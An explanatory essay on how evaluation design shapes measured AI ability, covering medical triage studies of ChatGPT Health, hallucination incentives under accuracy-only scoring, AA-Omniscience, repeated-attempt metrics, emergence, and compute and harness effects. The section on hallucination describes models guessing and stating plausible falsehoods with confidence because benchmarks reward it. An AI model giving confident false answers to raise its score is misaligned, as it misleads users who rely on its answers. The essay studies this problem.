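The prompt required the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

D was the only correct answer for four of the 60 vignettes. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. For another 24 vignettes, the researchers accepted either C or D. The 51.6% therefore comes from 64 responses about two conditions, and ChatGPT Health answered C in 33 of them.

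| Condition | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the 16 variants made little difference to the advice, so they were not 16 separate tests. After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four more: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

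Adding these responses to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. Their results support this conclusion better than a general failure rate of one in two, although almost all the evidence for the conclusion comes from asthma.

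### The same cases in different formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the result came from the test's format. The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. The models recommended the right level of care 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely and 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules.

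The researchers found the largest effect in one asthma case where they changed only the answer format. Each model answered the case 25 times in each format.

| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

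Chance can't explain such differences, but 25 repetitions of one case are weak evidence about other cases. The wording also mattered. When the researchers used a much shorter, patient-style description of the asthma attack, all five models chose emergency care every time, even when forced to answer with a letter.

The advantage of free text did not carry over to the original cases. When forced to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department on all 16 variants of the original asthma vignette without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only 7 of them, although it had chosen emergency care all 25 times with a forced letter in the comparison above. The effect of a forced letter on a given model therefore varies from case to case.

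*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) is further evidence that forced labels don't always lead models to miss emergencies. The chatbots also had to choose from four triage levels, but they under-triaged an emergency only 23 times in more than 1,600 responses to cases of all levels. The prompts defined the levels and included every fact needed to choose between them.

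In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variants, and varied the wording of the vignettes and the answer format separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewritten vignettes, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency. Six models then answered both wordings in both formats, a letter and free text. In the table, "correct" means the advice fell within the range the original study accepted.

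| Wording and answer form | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free text did slightly worse than the original format, and the patient's wording with a forced letter did best. The overall differences are small and vary by model. Claude Opus 4.6 did 9.2 points worse with the patient's wording in free text than with the original format, while three of the six models changed by less than a point. The statistical tests treat answers from different models to the same vignette as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

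Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance. They now say this claim doesn't hold in general, and have changed the title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability".

### Turning prose into a letter

The second study's emergency figures range from 16.7% to 50.0%, varying much more than its overall scores. When the models had to answer with a letter, every error came from the asthma vignette without measurements. In free text, they also appeared to miss many of the other emergencies, but these scores depend on how the judges converted the models' prose into letters.

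When a model answered in free text, two other language models assigned its advice a level from A to D. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. For the diabetic patient without measurements, the tested models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and advised the patient to check blood sugar and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable.

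Same-day advice falls between two levels, since it is sooner than C's 24 to 48 hours but less urgent than D's "now". The judges usually labeled it C, which counted as under-triage. Every emergency answer they scored below D received a C. The two vignettes without measurements, for which the models consistently gave same-day advice, accounted for 39 of the 48 labels below D. Rounding such advice up to D would have removed most of the apparent failures.

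However, rounding up isn't clearly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency by definition. A patient who reads "get seen today" may wait for an appointment, and one without a ketone meter has to notice that the advice still means going to the emergency department.

Even physicians disagreed about the correct answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician label 24 free-text answers, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed, and then review 15 disputed ones. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But in only 6 did the physician's own choice of care fall within the original study's accepted range. The physician also didn't agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department.

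That is one doctor's view of a small and unusually difficult sample. Three physicians had set the original levels from clinical guidelines, and they agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The disagreement still matters because 28 of the original 33 errors were in the asthma case. If C is acceptable for that patient, most of the main result no longer holds, regardless of the answer format.

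### What the original researchers say about the format

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but they had answered similar criticism during peer review. A reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health respond freely and then assigning its advice to a level. The researchers defended requiring a single letter, saying it made the results reproducible and reduced subjective interpretation. They confirmed that they had tried no other prompts, and added to the paper that a single letter can't capture hedged advice with several contingencies.

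The second study partly supports this defence. Free text moved the scoring problem from the model to the judges, who disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the answers. A forced letter at least requires the model to choose one answer.

The researchers also argued that the product would probably do no better with real patients, because their clear, complete vignettes represented ideal conditions. Patient-style wording alone did not support this, since it slightly improved overall accuracy when the answer had to be a letter. But the rewritten messages kept every fact, and Bean and colleagues' trial showed that people often leave out important ones.

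### What a new test would need

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They used models through developers' APIs, without ChatGPT Health's own settings. They also did not test the underlying model listed in the original study's log, a version of GPT-5 mini.

Readers also can't compare the six models' 16.7% directly with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the second study used only one of the 16 variants. On that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Even this comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because that was the only variant in which it sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department.

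The experiments also can't show whether the format changed the advice or just how it was scored. The models wrote a new response for each format, so a model that chose D and then wrote "get seen today" may have given less urgent advice the second time. To isolate the scoring, a tester could ask the model to choose a letter for the free-text answer it had just given, and compare that letter with the one the judges chose.

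Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three small open-weight models, using the same 60 cases. With patient-style wording, Gemma 3 4B scored 16.7 points higher in free text than when forced to choose a letter, but the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. In both formats, the classifiers were almost perfect when they used activity recorded while the model processed the case description, but they were less accurate when they used activity from just before the model chose a letter.

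This suggests that the format affects how a model produces an answer more than how it processes the case. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and much larger models may work differently.

The most important missing test would let the conversation continue after the model's first reply. In 60% of the second study's free-text answers, the advice depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose without asking questions, and in the second study nobody answered the models' questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can get the same facts. If a model asked the diabetic patient for a ketone reading, the script would supply one, and the tester would score the advice that followed.

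## How scoring rules decide what counts as ability

Two testers can agree on what a model wrote and still score it differently. In the triage studies, the judges scored only the recommended level of care, so a model got no points for asking the patient a sensible question. Testers also have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer, whether it must succeed on one attempt or on all of them, and whether to give credit for a partly correct answer.

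### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's answer to a question has probability p of being correct. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. The expected score is p for answering and 0 for declining, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being correct.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

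p − (1 − p)L,

which is above 0 only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A tester who wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t).

The last column of the table shows the expected score for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
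| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The same model should therefore answer on the first two tests and decline on the others. To avoid negative scores, a tester can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring helps sustain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.

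The argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such facts, a well-calibrated model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

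Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair reply containing hallucinations 5 or 6, so a false answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

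The revised paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct when told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 20.2% |

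o4-mini is the better model if judged only by accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and scored slightly higher than o4-mini. It had scored lower on the ordinary test because it declined to answer some questions, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

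Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard. In their simple version, a model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models they tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each wrong answer lost 1 point, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and raised the other three models' scores too.

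The researchers recommend an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. The reversal above did not depend on this, since the models in that comparison were not told the penalty. Stating it raised the average scores of all four models that lacked the safeguard, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

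These experiments show that scoring by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look harmful. They do not show how often developers have rejected such safeguards for this reason, or how many of today's hallucinations result from it. The evidence that rewards during training affect guessing is more direct. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small model, with full credit for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model then declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that changing the reward for declining shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

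No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so stating the penalty makes a test less like ordinary use. A test that leaves the penalty unstated can measure whether a model judges the stakes without being told them, if the tester can decide how heavily to penalize each mistake.

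### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

The best-known test with a penalty is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields, which models answer without search or other tools. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, includes an instruction to be clear when they don't know because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but it doesn't specify how much better.

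A second model sorts the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The two main measures besides accuracy are

- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so a model raises its expected score by answering when its confidence is above 50%.

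The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The rate is easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers 10 correctly, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of only 50%, although it gives users 4.5 times as many false answers.

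In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher, at about −6, even though it answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guess more, but in September, before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that their hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for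 GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The penalty for wrong answers determines which model leads. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it answers another 22% of questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. The two would tie if each wrong answer deducted a little over half a point, and a larger penalty would put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead.

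Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include penalties for wrong answers, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Version 5.0 of its general Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to Sebastian Raschka.

### One success or success every time

A tester who runs a task several times can count it as solved if any try succeeds or only if every try does. If each of k tries has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

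- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the chance that all k tries succeed is p^k

Researchers usually write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, pass@8 is over 99.9%, while pass^8 is about 6%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

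Both formulas assume that tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which an average score does not guarantee. The table shows three imaginary models that all score 70% on a single try.

| How the 70% arises | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every question 7 times in 10 | 99.99% | 6% |
| Always solves half the questions, solves the rest 4 times in 10 | 99% | 50% |
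| Always solves 7 questions in 10, never the rest | 70% | 70% |

A tester therefore has to run each question several times to measure consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues used six runs of each prompt to calculate the chance that four runs drawn from those six would all be correct. For a prompt with five correct runs, that chance is one third, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the failed one.

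The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all 16 tries, four at each variant. Most of that drop came from the variants, which changed only details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. When the prompt stayed the same, all four tries succeeded 93.8% to 97.5% of the time. When the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group of variants, they usually failed on only one prompt.

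Gemini 4 Carbon's results on repeated tries at the same prompt were not independent. The model was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, so independent tries would give four correct answers in a row about 84% of the time. The actual figure was 93.8%, because the model failed some prompts repeatedly and others hardly ever. Failures on different variants were much closer to independent. If they had been fully independent, the model would have gotten all 16 tries right, four on each of four variants, 77.4% of the time (93.8% to the fourth power). It actually did so 80.5% of the time.

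The strict measure also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to succeed. Some of the gap came from refusals, which count as failures. Excluding refusals and a few replies that hit the length limit, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

A scoring rule that requires only one success in 16 tries can hide a real improvement. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its maximum reasoning effort instead of a low setting, its chance of at least one success rose only from 99.3% to 100%, but its chance of getting all 16 right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%.

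Nobody measured how often people would get all 16 right. The human testers tried only one prompt from each group, once and without tools, and were correct 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The 85.8% is therefore evidence that the models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

Counting a single success among many attempts makes sense when someone can easily recognise it. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can ask for a hundred attempts and keep the one that passes. A patient who gets eight different pieces of advice has no such program, so the unreliability that Laban and Hayashi found in split conversations matters much more to her than the best result from ten runs.

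### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities

The calculation for repeated success also applies to the steps within a single long answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake makes the result wrong.

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
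| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If each correct step earns a tenth of a point, scores rise steadily down the table, but if only a perfect answer counts, they stay near zero until per-step accuracy reaches 0.8 and then rise rapidly. As with repeated tries, the calculation assumes independent errors, so a model that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better.

Scoring rules matter in a long dispute about how abilities appear as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, the next model might have a dangerous ability that its predecessors gave no sign of.

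Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had produced some of these sudden jumps. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) restates their point with a metric of the form xⁿ, which is also the form of the ten-step table, where n is 10. If researchers test only a few model sizes, a smooth curve can look like a leap. A small test makes this worse. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 per step would solve an average of 0.6 problems, and would more likely than not solve none. The researchers would then record an ability of zero, although the model gets most steps right.

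*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes further evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues. They found no emergent abilities under most of the metrics used in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks that process images, which shows that experimental design alone can create it. But the survey questions their criterion for emergence and argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still show abrupt changes under other metrics.

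A stronger objection is that a smooth metric can improve even when the model has gained no ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this case for multiple-choice questions. One smooth metric measures only the probability the model assigns to the correct option. That probability can rise while the probabilities of the wrong options rise too, so the metric can improve without the model getting better at telling correct options from wrong ones.

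The paper makes a similar point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, all equally likely to be correct. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

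The same paper compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. It reports that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even when continuous metrics are used. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from such results that the mathematical form of a metric can't settle the question, because a tester also has to ask whether the metric reflects mastery of the task. It also cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities partly to examples in the prompt, which models can learn from without further training.

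*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that a sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score does not by itself show that the model changed sharply, but not the broader claim that every jump is an illusion.

A jump in the share of problems solved still matters when accuracy per step has risen smoothly. A model that goes from 11% to 60% on ten-step problems has become far more useful to someone who needs the whole solution, and possibly far more dangerous. A tester who had tracked accuracy per step could have seen the rise coming.

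All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks where a partly correct answer is useless or harmful. A proof with one false step does not establish its conclusion, and a payment will not arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong. The rule suits summaries poorly, because most readers would still find a summary useful if it covered nine of ten points. Coding benchmarks give a change no credit if it fails one required test, but a change that passes every test may still not satisfy a human reviewer.

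GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents and counts a task as passed only if the response meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 26.2%. If each task had 13 independent criteria, these pass rates would correspond to meeting about 92% and 90% of the criteria. The pass rate is a reasonable guide for a firm that will use the output unchecked, but it gives little indication of how much work is left for an employee who will correct it.

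Testers can also give partial credit while treating certain errors as disqualifying. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, gives credit for the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a safety rule. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, which could leave a lawyer who filed the document worse off than if they had filed nothing.

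## Prompts, tools and computing budgets

One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line work, is to fit a statistical model to data. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that on a machine with too little memory, the installation crashes before the agent has written any of its solution, while the same approach works on a machine with more memory.

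A success is good evidence that a model can do a task, unless it guessed or found the answer somewhere. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the set-up may have kept the model from using an ability it has.

### Prompts, tools and the agent loop

Prompt wording now makes little difference on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, published in late 2025, the research group Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain the whole range. Scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Epoch AI adds that wording mattered more for older models and can still matter a lot for agents.

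On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the largest single influence on agents' scores. But a new harness usually changes the tools, prompts and loop together, so these figures don't show how much the tools alone contributed.

Harnesses can also affect rankings. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% in OpenAI's Codex, which puts it between the two. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so none of these differences is certain.

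Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they act. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in several harnesses. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. But maximum effort made Claude Sonnet 5.5 far more consistent in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions. A tester who wants a model's best performance therefore has to try several settings.

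### Token limits and repeated attempts

Most tests limit how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model can read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised these limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The table shows each model's average gain when it could continue past the usual limit.

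| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

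The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small, but the usual limits there are already high. Terminal-Bench's 7.3 million tokens, for example, is roughly what the models used within the benchmark's usual time limit of 3.3 hours. A large budget can still help coding agents. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on coding tasks by about 25%.

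On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. That fits the HealthBench result, since models have no tools there. But models also have no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and they still gained 12 points with more computing.

Token budgets have some of their largest effects on hacking tasks. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For shorter hacking tasks, AISI measured task length by how long a human would need, and estimated the length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50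 million tokens.

A tester can also divide a token budget among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, probably because hard problems need long, uninterrupted work.

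The models could submit any number of answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain is inflated, because the scorer gave credit if any submission was correct, so the model never had to choose a final answer.

When testers run each task only once, the score depends partly on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If a developer runs each version once and finds a two-point improvement, the difference may be due only to chance.

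### The machines behind the test

Anthropic measured the effect of hardware by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on memory and processing power. In the strictest version, the system stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that amount, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The test had become easier because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

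On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points between agents unless the testers used matching machines.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits. The tasks were run with plenty of spare resources, and limits were then chosen that did not affect the results. An earlier update, version 2.1, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, some because valid solutions could not finish within the limits. After the corrections, at least one agent had solved every task.

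Many companies host the same open-weight model, and test results can also depend on which host the tester uses. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty replies or cut replies off early. One way of accessing gpt-oss dropped the tester's reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through a widely used standard one, so a tester who knew only the lower score could easily have attributed it to the model.

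### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over whether a test had measured a model's limits or the limits of the test itself began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger without changing the rules.

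In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg, and then move them back on top of it afterwards. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves needed. The models had to list every move without tools and in at most 64,000 tokens. A program checked the list and failed it if any move broke the rules or the discs ended in the wrong place.

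Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models on puzzles of different sizes. All five did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

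Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test's design had caused the apparent collapse. One objection was about the output limit. The third column below is based on Lawsen's estimate that each move takes about 10 tokens. The last column is a separate calculation that assumes a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
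|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

A list for 13 discs does not fit into 64,000 tokens, and one for 15 discs needs five times that many. If a model writes the list once in its working and again in its answer, even a list for 12 discs does not fit.

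Lawsen also pointed out that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model that correctly identified the puzzle as unsolvable would have failed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication of the work, also criticises the unsolvable puzzles.

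Lawsen asked four models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. The models succeeded nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues answered in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes less than 3,000 tokens. Their first illegal move typically came well before the end of the list, at around move 40 for eight discs. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

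The output limit therefore can't explain where the collapse began. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked models for complete Tower of Hanoi solutions, and none of the answers hit the limit. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that most of the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it contains an illegal move.

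Accumulating mistakes, as in the ten-step problems described earlier, are a better explanation. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would appear to collapse between five and ten discs. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea, that random word choice causes the collapse, by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero. The model still collapsed, which rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

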